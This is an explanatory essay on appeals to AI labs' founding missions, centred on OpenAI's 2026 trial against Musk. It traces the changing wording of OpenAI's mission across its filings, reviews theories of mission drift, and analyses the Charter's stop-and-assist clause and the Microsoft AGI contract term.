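# Appeals to an AI lab's original mission in industry disputes

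## What a founding mission is and what force it has

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop digital intelligence for the good of "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2026, two of its founders drew opposite conclusions from that commitment in a federal courtroom in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI at the start and was now suing it, took the commitment to rule out what it had become. "I could've started it as a for-profit and I specifically chose not to", he testified, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought OpenAI had fulfilled the commitment. He told the jury that it had created "this extremely large charity", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported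 in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). He also argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Each man can find support in the announcement. Its writers professed confidence that "the goal and the structure are right", which suggests two separate things, a goal that stays and a structure that might change. That helps Altman. But the freedom from financial return stands inside the sentence about the goal, and that helps Musk. (Both men spoke of a charity. As Reuters noted, the word appears nowhere in the post.)

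Musk's case is an appeal to the original mission, meaning an argument that an organisation should or should not do something because of what it said when it was founded. Such an argument moves in three steps, from what the founding text said, to what has changed since, to what should follow. Musk argues that OpenAI's founding text committed it to being a nonprofit, that it then built a for-profit business with Microsoft's money, and that a court should therefore undo the change. Someone can accept any one of these steps and reject the next. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, disputed the first. He told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever or open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Altman disputed the second by describing the for-profit business as the way to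 fund the mission. The third step raises a different problem, because a person may be right that an organisation has broken its word and still have no standing to do anything about it.

Five AI developers have faced arguments of this kind. OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. xAI, which Musk launched in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for releasing models with open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

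### Who can enforce which text

People in these disputes quote sources ranging from legal documents to interviews. The most binding is the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a US corporation and states its purpose. A nonprofit's directors must use its money for that purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they don't. They can usually amend the certificate, but they must generally still use the nonprofit's existing assets for the old purpose.

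That last rule comes from the idea of a charitable trust, in which the law requires whoever holds the assets to use them for a stated charitable purpose. Suppose a woman gives a hospital $1 million to run a free clinic. The account is in the hospital's name, but the hospital may not spend the money on a private surgery wing, even a very profitable one. It may move the clinic to a better building or change its opening hours, because those are choices about method. If free clinics become pointless, say because the state starts to pay for everyone's care, a court can redirect the money to the nearest workable purpose, but the hospital's board cannot do so on its own. The patients lose most from a breach but usually have no right to sue, and the attorney general acts for the public in their place.

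The same logic applies when a whole nonprofit turns into a business. The management scholar Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, gives the example of Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health plan that became a for-profit insurer in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit health foundation, which kept most of its value in charitable use. One of the two claims Musk took to trial was breach of charitable trust (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

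A donor who attaches written conditions makes a restricted gift and can, in many states, ask a court to enforce them, while a donor who gives without conditions has a much weaker claim. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and acknowledged in testimony that no contract governed the donation. He had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the company's certificate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit", he said. However, the writer Kristin Todd describes work by two Baylor University professors, Charles Madden and Van Gray, on how large gifts with stipulations can themselves pull a nonprofit away from its mission.

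A for-profit company can also write a mission into its certificate by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries themselves, so a mission to benefit humanity does not give members of the public a right to sue.

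Under Section 367 of the Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook. At the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien reported for OpenAI in May 2026, 2% comes to about $17 billion. For a company with shares on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A stock-market listing may well be a step away from OpenAI's mission, but it would also cut the shareholding needed to sue over that mission from billions of dollars to $2 million.

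PBC shareholders also receive a report on the stated benefit, which Ebrahim describes as an annual report to shareholders and the public. Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, unless the company's certificate or bylaws require more.

An agreement with a regulator binds only those who sign it, but it may have more practical force than a public benefit corporation's purpose clause, since a public official can enforce it without owning shares. OpenAI reached one with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, as a condition of its restructuring. Under that agreement, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a product's release.

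Form 990, the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit, has a line on which the organisation must "briefly describe" its mission or most significant activities. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that this line has legal weight because the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, can use it to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. That weight is indirect, since nobody outside the tax authority can enforce the wording, and a nonprofit can change it on the next year's return. The line also provides a dated public record, which is useful to anyone who wants to show that a mission has changed.

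Below this level the texts are voluntary. They include the OpenAI Charter, a list of principles from April 2018, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards Anthropic will apply to its models' capabilities. Blog posts and interviews rank lowest. No outsider can enforce any of these as a promise unless a separate statute or contract makes it a duty. The publisher can also edit them. Two copies of OpenAI's founding announcement survive from the week it was published in 2015, one in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and a partial one in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). In both, OpenAI wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own website the phrase is now "as possible".

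Lawyers use founding texts as evidence of what the parties understood, even when the texts are unenforceable. Musk's lawyer began his opening statement by quoting OpenAI's early mission. These texts also help labs recruit. OpenAI's 2015 announcement includes the hope that its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", and researchers who took a job on that basis have a grievance if the goal changes, whether or not a court would hear it.

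### Drift, goal displacement and adaptation

At the second step of the argument, critics usually charge an organisation with mission drift, a worry that predates the term. Sociologists speak of goal displacement when an organisation's means, such as its own survival or growth, replace the end that justified them. Robert Michels described this in 1911 in European socialist parties, whose officials came to protect the party organisation at the expense of its programme. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (Battilana et al., 2022) traces today's talk of mission drift to this tradition, and in particular to the sociologist Philip Selznick, who in 1957 warned leaders to rise above a "cult of efficiency".

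Scholars of nonprofits first looked to commerce as the cause of mission drift. The economist Burton Weisbrod had urged nonprofits to avoid unrelated business activities, mainly because he feared drift. *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift* (Jones 2007) examined that advice and concluded that commercial ventures are one of several causes of drift, and not the most threatening. This matters for AI companies, whose critics tend to treat the arrival of investors as the only cause.

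Later work turned to hybrids, organisations that pursue a social mission by selling things. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguish two types. A differentiated hybrid runs its commercial and charitable activities side by side, like a museum with a gift shop. An integrated hybrid serves both aims through one activity, like a bakery that exists to employ former prisoners. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*, treat preventing drift as a principal task of governance in such organisations. AI labs are closer to the bakery by their own account, since they say the model that earns subscription fees is also what will benefit humanity. Drift is harder to spot in a lab of this kind than in a museum, where the accounts would show exhibition money being spent on the gift shop.

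Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, by contrast, argued in 1978 that organisations change their goals whenever survival demands it. In Tremblay Boire's (2014) summary, they see drift as "not only normal but expected". On their theory, whoever controls a resource that an organisation cannot do without gains power over it. OpenAI's need for money fits this description. In 2015 its funders committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it foresaw a need to invest billions, largely in computing power, and presented the new company as a way to raise capital "while still serving our mission". The theory explains why a lab in that position would change, but it does not address whether the change was good.

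In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Grimes, Williams and Zhao tried to bring the two traditions together. They define mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders see as central and distinctive about it. People who notice such a gap judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changing world. A company can stay faithful to its identity and still fail, as the video-rental chain Blockbuster did when it recommitted to its shops while Netflix grew. Drift can therefore be good or bad, and in an article for investors Grimes (2019) called the assumption that it must do harm "lazy and often false". On this account, outsiders forgive a departure more readily when leaders have visibly planned it. Google's mission was to organise the world's information, and most people saw its moves into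 robotics and biotechnology as extensions of that identity.

This is a decent theory of which changes the public will accept, but it is much less helpful on which ones the public ought to accept. Grimes and colleagues list ways organisations defend themselves against the charge of drift, including "containing" (keeping the deviation quiet or playing it down), "justifying" (arguing that it fits the existing mission) and "abstracting" (broadening the mission until it covers the new activity). If drift depends only on what the audience perceives, a company that is good enough at these defences never counts as drifting, however much it changes.

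Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object on other grounds. Earlier scholars had understood drift as slow and unintentional, and often recognised only in retrospect. They argue that applying the word to a planned and announced decision blurs the line between drift and ordinary strategic change. They also doubt that audiences are more forgiving when a departure is planned, because audiences tend to punish clear and deliberate departures more harshly than accidental ones. Their main objection is to the assumption that an organisation has a single mission. Where it has several, the same move can look on-mission to one group and like drift to another, and in an integrated hybrid observers may have no clear reference point for judging drift. In their reply, *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao extended the argument about competing values to all organisations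 and kept perception in the definition of drift.

In a dispute about what an organisation owes the public, it makes more sense to define mission drift by aims than by perception, as a lasting move of the organisation's actual aims away from its stated purpose. Legitimate updating is then a change in wording, method or structure that still serves that purpose and is made openly by the people entitled to make it. These definitions leave much open to dispute, including how to establish an organisation's actual aims.

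Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, has had a similar dispute. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused lenders of drifting from their mission when many of them became for-profit companies. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, the criticism receded once defenders argued that only public capital could bring microfinance to enough poor people. Altman's defence of OpenAI is nearly the same. Researchers could also test for drift in microfinance by looking at loan sizes, because a lender whose average loan keeps growing has probably moved on to richer customers. There is no agreed measure like this for a mission as broad as the benefit of humanity, so people who accuse an AI lab of drift mostly have to argue from its texts and its conduct.

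## How OpenAI's mission was reworded between 2015 and 2025

OpenAI stated its purpose in writing twice in the week it began, in quite different words. On 8 December 2015 Jonathan Levy, later its secretary and treasurer, filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. A copy survives with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it used to register as a charity in California. Under the certificate, OpenAI exists to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and it does not exist for anyone's private gain. A later article of the certificate irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to these purposes. The certificate does not mention safety, humanity or human-level AI.

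The public announcement followed three days later and gave OpenAI's goal as benefiting humanity as a whole, without any need to earn a return. Its original wording, which Conn preserved, treated safety as a limit on how widely to spread AI. The certificate was firmer than the announcement about open source but less firm about money. OpenAI later copied the announcement's wording into its tax returns.

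### Two mission statements at once

A Form 990 covers one calendar year, and OpenAI has tended to sign it the following November. Willison, who compared the mission statements in all nine returns, lists one change under 2018. But OpenAI filed that return on 15 November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofit filings.

In its Form 990 tax returns for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI repeated the announcement's goal and added that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The promise to share was the first part OpenAI removed, starting with its return for 2018. In the return for 2020, which its chief operating officer signed in November 2021, OpenAI shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity".

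OpenAI rewrote more of the line for 2021. Its goal of advancing digital intelligence became a mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and where it had wanted to help the world build safe AI, it now meant to develop and deploy safe AI itself. In OpenAI's return for 2022 it added an adverb, so that the AI it built would be AI "that safely benefits humanity". It kept this wording in OpenAI's return for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024. Then, in OpenAI's return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, a single sentence replaced the whole passage: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." (The missing apostrophe is in the original.)

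The 2025 wording of OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, comes from the opening sentence of the Charter it published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. The wording had legal force by 23 April 2020, when OpenAI filed an amended certificate of incorporation with the same purpose, according to *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) whose signatories include law professors and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI therefore had one purpose in its certificate and another on its tax return for more than five years.

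| Document | Purpose or mission | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 8 December 2015 | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | None |
| Announcement, 11 December 2015 | "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Distribution as wide "as is possible safely" |
| Returns for 2016 and 2017 | The announcement's goal, plus a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "safe AI technology" |
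| Charter, April 2018 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | "safe and beneficial AGI", in the next sentence |
| Returns for 2018 (filed November 2019) and 2019 | As in 2017, without the wish to share | "safe AI technology" |
| Amended certificate, 23 April 2020 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None in this clause |
| Return for 2020, signed November 2021 | "benefit humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "safe AI technology" |
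| Return for 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return | "safe AI technology" |
| Returns for 2022 and 2023 (the later one signed November 2024) | "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| Return for 2024, signed November 2025 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None |

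### The words missing from the 2024 return

Ebrahim noticed the new sentence while reading the return and argued that it showed OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". He also pointed to OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business and a press report that it had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He acknowledged that OpenAI still discusses safety on its website, but thought people would struggle to hold its boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

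The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), part of the restructuring settlement, requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This is a strong rule, but the mission statement they must apply doesn't mention safety.

Gioino (2026), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word "safely" had appeared in every previous filing. Gioino's own list of the texts shows that OpenAI used the word only in its returns for 2022 and 2023. The list also contains six wordings, which makes five changes rather than the six in the title. The claim about "safely" is closer to the truth if it refers to safety in general. The 2024 return was the first with a mission line that didn't mention safety, and all eight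 earlier returns contain the phrase "safe AI technology".

OpenAI may have changed the wording only to make its documents consistent. The 2024 sentence is the Charter's without the definition of AGI, and the certificate had contained it for five years. Altman signed the return three weeks after OpenAI concluded its agreement with California, and the form already carried the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation. A lawyer comparing the documents at about that time would have noticed the one that didn't match. The old phrase also remains further down the same return, where OpenAI explains why it set up a safety committee by citing the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". OpenAI would probably have removed the phrase there too if it had wanted to erase the word "safely".

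OpenAI revised the mission statement on its tax form for 2020, 2021 and 2022, each time after amending the certificate, and the last revision strengthened the language on safety. OpenAI told the tax authority in its 2022 return that its board reviews and approves the full form, so the directors would have seen the wording too. OpenAI also had short versions of its mission that mentioned safety. In 2019 it described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an OpenAI investor agreement, gives the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Either version would have brought the tax form broadly into line while keeping the reference to safety.

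OpenAI had also made an earlier cut. In its return for 2022, it reported that its affiliates had a legal duty to pursue the mission, which included "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" and work "unencumbered by profit incentives". Its return for 2023 kept the legal duty but left out that explanation.

The tidying-up account is probably right about where the 2024 sentence came from, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI picked the version with the fewest commitments. The loss of "safely" seems less important than the loss of the phrase about financial return, since "safely" had appeared in only two returns and OpenAI still writes about safety elsewhere. The phrase about financial return dated from 2015, and OpenAI had kept it in six returns filed after it began taking investors' money. The Charter has no equivalent. A defender could answer that the phrase only ever described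 the nonprofit, which still has no shareholders, but OpenAI dropped it within weeks of a restructuring that gave investors stock in the company. OpenAI dropped the aim of distributing benefits "evenly" at the same time, and that word is not in the Charter either.

Critics of the restructuring had one reason to welcome the new wording. Hedley and colleagues had insisted that "building AGI is not its mission", yet OpenAI's returns for 2021 to 2023 gave its mission as building general-purpose AI. In 2024 the verb became "ensure". OpenAI has described its mission both ways. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its letter to California's attorney general, first quotes the Charter and a few pages later gives the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The choice of verb matters a great deal for arguments about money. If the mission is to develop AGI, falling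 behind richer rivals defeats it, and raising capital serves it almost by definition. If the mission is for AGI to go well whoever builds it, OpenAI still has to show that its own success helps.

OpenAI has described the rewording in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Gioino quotes it as saying "We rephrased our mission" and that the words changed "to serve the same goal". She presents this as a comment on the latest change, but it seems to explain the adoption of the AGI sentence years earlier, because its description of the plan to build safe AGI comes from the March 2019 announcement. In its 2025 letter, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that the founders "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and that this had remained its "North Star". Neither of the December 2015 texts contains the term AGI.

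OpenAI's founders were already writing about human-level AI and hoped to build an institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". But they also wrote a condition about money into their goal. The later mission sentence about AGI names only an outcome, which a company can pursue through almost any structure. The change looks like the defence against charges of drift that Grimes and colleagues call abstracting.

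### What "open" meant

OpenAI's early promises of openness varied in strength. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not use the term "open source". Its certificate of incorporation did use the term, but qualified it with "seek to" and "when applicable". OpenAI made its strongest promises in its September 2016 application for tax exemption, as described in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It told the tax authority that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open source licences. It added that it expected to have no part in making commercial products, though it meant to keep ownership of its intellectual property.

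Eight months before that application, the founders had discussed sharing less of their work. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, about an article on the dangers of open AI. The article discussed the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves extremely fast. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup".

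OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it, as proof that he had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The published extract breaks off at an ellipsis. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* gives the missing words, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

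The email is good evidence that Sutskever expected from the start that OpenAI would become less open, for safety reasons. It also counts against Musk personally, although his one-word reply to a message with several points is only weak agreement. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI had promised anyone else. Researchers who joined because of the public commitment could not have known that the research director saw openness partly as a temporary hiring tool. After the email, OpenAI still told the tax authority that sharing was central to its mission. The email and the application are compatible if the application described only the early years, but the passages ABC News quotes do not include that limit.

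OpenAI announced the change before it altered the tax form. It wrote in the Charter that it was publishing most of its research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. Nineteen months later, it filed the return that left out the promise to share plans. OpenAI gave a clearer public warning and reason for this rewording than for any other.

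OpenAI also changed what it shared. In its return for 2020, it listed as an accomplishment that it had given "select, approved developers" access to GPT-3, a large language model, through an interface that let them build it into their own apps. OpenAI reviewed each app before it went live. By 2024 it said it advanced its mission through open-source contributions and the free version of its product, which hundreds of millions of people used. That is closer to the meaning Sutskever gave to "open" in 2016 than to anything OpenAI told the public at the time.

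### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI filed the return that omitted the promise to share eight months after becoming partly a business. On 11 March 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a new company that would employ most of its staff and could take investors' money. OpenAI justified the new company by the cost of computing power. As an example, it wrote in its 2025 letter that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

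Donations had fallen far short of the billions that OpenAI expected to need. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk suggested the $1 billion commitment in the 2015 announcement "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. After the new company opened, the contributions reported on the nonprofit's tax returns fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and $1,611 in 2022.

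Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result.

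A cap of 100 times the investment is very high. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, according to Ebrahim, so its returns on that money were capped at $100 billion. The cap did little to protect the mission if OpenAI became merely a very successful software company, because investors could take most of the gains without reaching their caps. It protected the mission in the scenario the founders cared about most, in which OpenAI built AGI and earned what they imagined, because nearly all the gains would then go to the nonprofit.

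The new company was in some tension with OpenAI's 2016 statement to the tax authority that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that nonprofits may develop such plans later if they report them on their annual returns, which OpenAI had done. In its 2022 return, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no written policy on joint ventures with its partnership. It relied instead on its control of the company and on terms that put its charitable purposes ahead of profit.

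OpenAI also said in 2019 that its daily work was not changing and that it was focused on developing new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. It released an API for GPT-3 in 2020.

People who appeal to OpenAI's founding mission disagree about whether OpenAI breached it in 2019. Musk argues that building a for-profit business was the betrayal. Hedley and colleagues accept that OpenAI needed the capital and praise the safeguards that came with it, but they quote the 2019 announcement to argue against the later restructuring. In that announcement, OpenAI left itself room to "update our implementation as the world changes", but in the next sentence it declared itself committed to its mission, "legally and personally", however the world evolved.

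## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival

OpenAI's most unusual promise, made in its Charter of April 2018, was to stop competing with a suitable rival that was about to build AGI first, and to help it instead. This stop-and-assist clause follows from OpenAI's definition of success, under which it could fulfil its mission by helping others and so had no reason in principle to insist on building AGI itself. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

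OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Its stated reason was a fear that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Two labs running level each have a reason to skip a month-long safety test, because the other may not wait. If one drops out and lends its people and computers to the other, the remaining lab has time for the test. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it suggested that the promise would typically apply once the rival had a "better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

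OpenAI made a firm promise ("we commit") but wrote only what the triggering condition "might be", and it named nobody to decide whether that condition had been met. In the Charter's next principle, it also said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for safety would not be enough. OpenAI therefore intends to stay at the front of the race until the condition is met, although the clause is supposed to end that race.

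No outsider could have sued to enforce the clause. It did have some force inside OpenAI from 2019, when investors and employees agreed that the Charter came before profit, because an investor would have struggled to object if OpenAI had stopped competing. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit foundation has also had approval rights over safety and security decisions, according to a November update from Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter. The foundation could use that power to make the company stop releasing models, but it is harder to see how it could make the company help a competitor, except by appointing directors who wanted to.

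### Applying the clause in late 2026

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since it presents itself as a safety-focused lab and competes with OpenAI for the lead. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) argued that the split between the two companies had led to something like a race towards ever more powerful models. In 2018, OpenAI said it feared something close to this.

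OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether Anthropic is "value-aligned", and it has given reasons to expect that it would say no. In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI defended its changes of structure by pointing to competition from "for-profit companies who are focused on private gain". If it meant all its main rivals, then none of them is value-aligned by that standard. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military access to its models, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). An outsider might see the refusal as a sign that Anthropic is safety-conscious, but OpenAI could see it as a sign that the two companies' values differ.

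Anthropic's critics would also dispute that it is safety-conscious enough. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in late 2026 that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and called the standard it holds up to the industry "still woefully inadequate".

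If "value-aligned" required agreement on every such question, OpenAI would never have to help anyone. A more reasonable test is whether the rival takes the danger seriously enough to make sacrifices because of it, and Altman has come close to conceding that Anthropic does. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

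The Charter also leaves the definition of AGI unclear. It refers to systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, but OpenAI did not explain whether "most" is measured by the number of jobs or the money they earn, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, a company whose models beat nearly every programmer and mathematician could still be far from AGI, because its models can't nurse patients or lay bricks. If only work at a computer counts, AGI is much closer.

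Some of the labs' forecasts fall inside the two-year window. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House to expect "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals. Another OpenAI post that month, *Research acceleration*, gave March 2028 as the target. An automated researcher would not be AGI by the Charter's definition, since research is a small part of the economy, but it could speed up work on later AI systems.

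These are targets and expectations from companies that benefit from seeming close to success, so they don't establish a probability above one half. Even if they did, that would not be enough to trigger the clause, which applies only if the rival is close to building AGI "before we do". A forecast that everyone will build AGI soon doesn't show who is ahead. OpenAI's own target makes it less likely to invoke the clause, because a company that expects to succeed by 2028 will not readily agree that a rival will succeed first.

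Outsiders have little chance of settling who is ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI is one of those developers. It would need to know how close Anthropic is to apply the clause, and Anthropic has a competitive reason to hide that. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

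Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators with that access could probably judge whether a lab was close to AGI. But Anthropic describes their job as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and tracking key metrics, and anyone judging whether the stop-and-assist clause applied would also have to tell a competitor what they found.

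It is also unclear what assisting would mean. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory that could have sent its researchers and code to another lab. Now it has shareholders, enormous computing contracts and hundreds of millions of users. Its help could range from sharing safety research to a merger, and the larger forms of help would run into competition law. Constantin reported that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver just so that the labs could coordinate their pace. A company that stopped competing and put its resources behind its largest rival would need a much broader exception.

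OpenAI also seems to have assumed a single leader when it wrote the clause. If it joined Anthropic tomorrow, Google, xAI and the Chinese labs would still be competing, and the combined lab would have more power than any company has now. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". A race among fewer labs may still be safer, particularly if the two strongest no longer have to compete with each other, but that is a weaker benefit than the one OpenAI had in mind, which was giving the leader time to be careful.

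### How AGI became a contract term

The Charter's definition of AGI stayed vague, but OpenAI needed a more precise one for its business. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. This arrangement suited the mission because investors could earn money from everything OpenAI built on the way to AGI, while the nonprofit kept control of AGI itself.

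In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. They described a 2023 agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test is very different from the Charter's. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that outperforms people at only a few jobs, or build a system that outperforms them at most jobs and give it away. One advantage of the profit test was that accountants could check it, at least roughly.

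The two tests also gave OpenAI opposite incentives. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which would free its technology from Microsoft's rights. Under the stop-and-assist clause, it stands to gain from insisting that AGI is still far away, because it can then keep competing. OpenAI could have taken both positions without contradicting itself, because the contract concerned its own progress and the clause concerns a rival's.

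In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel verified such a declaration. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

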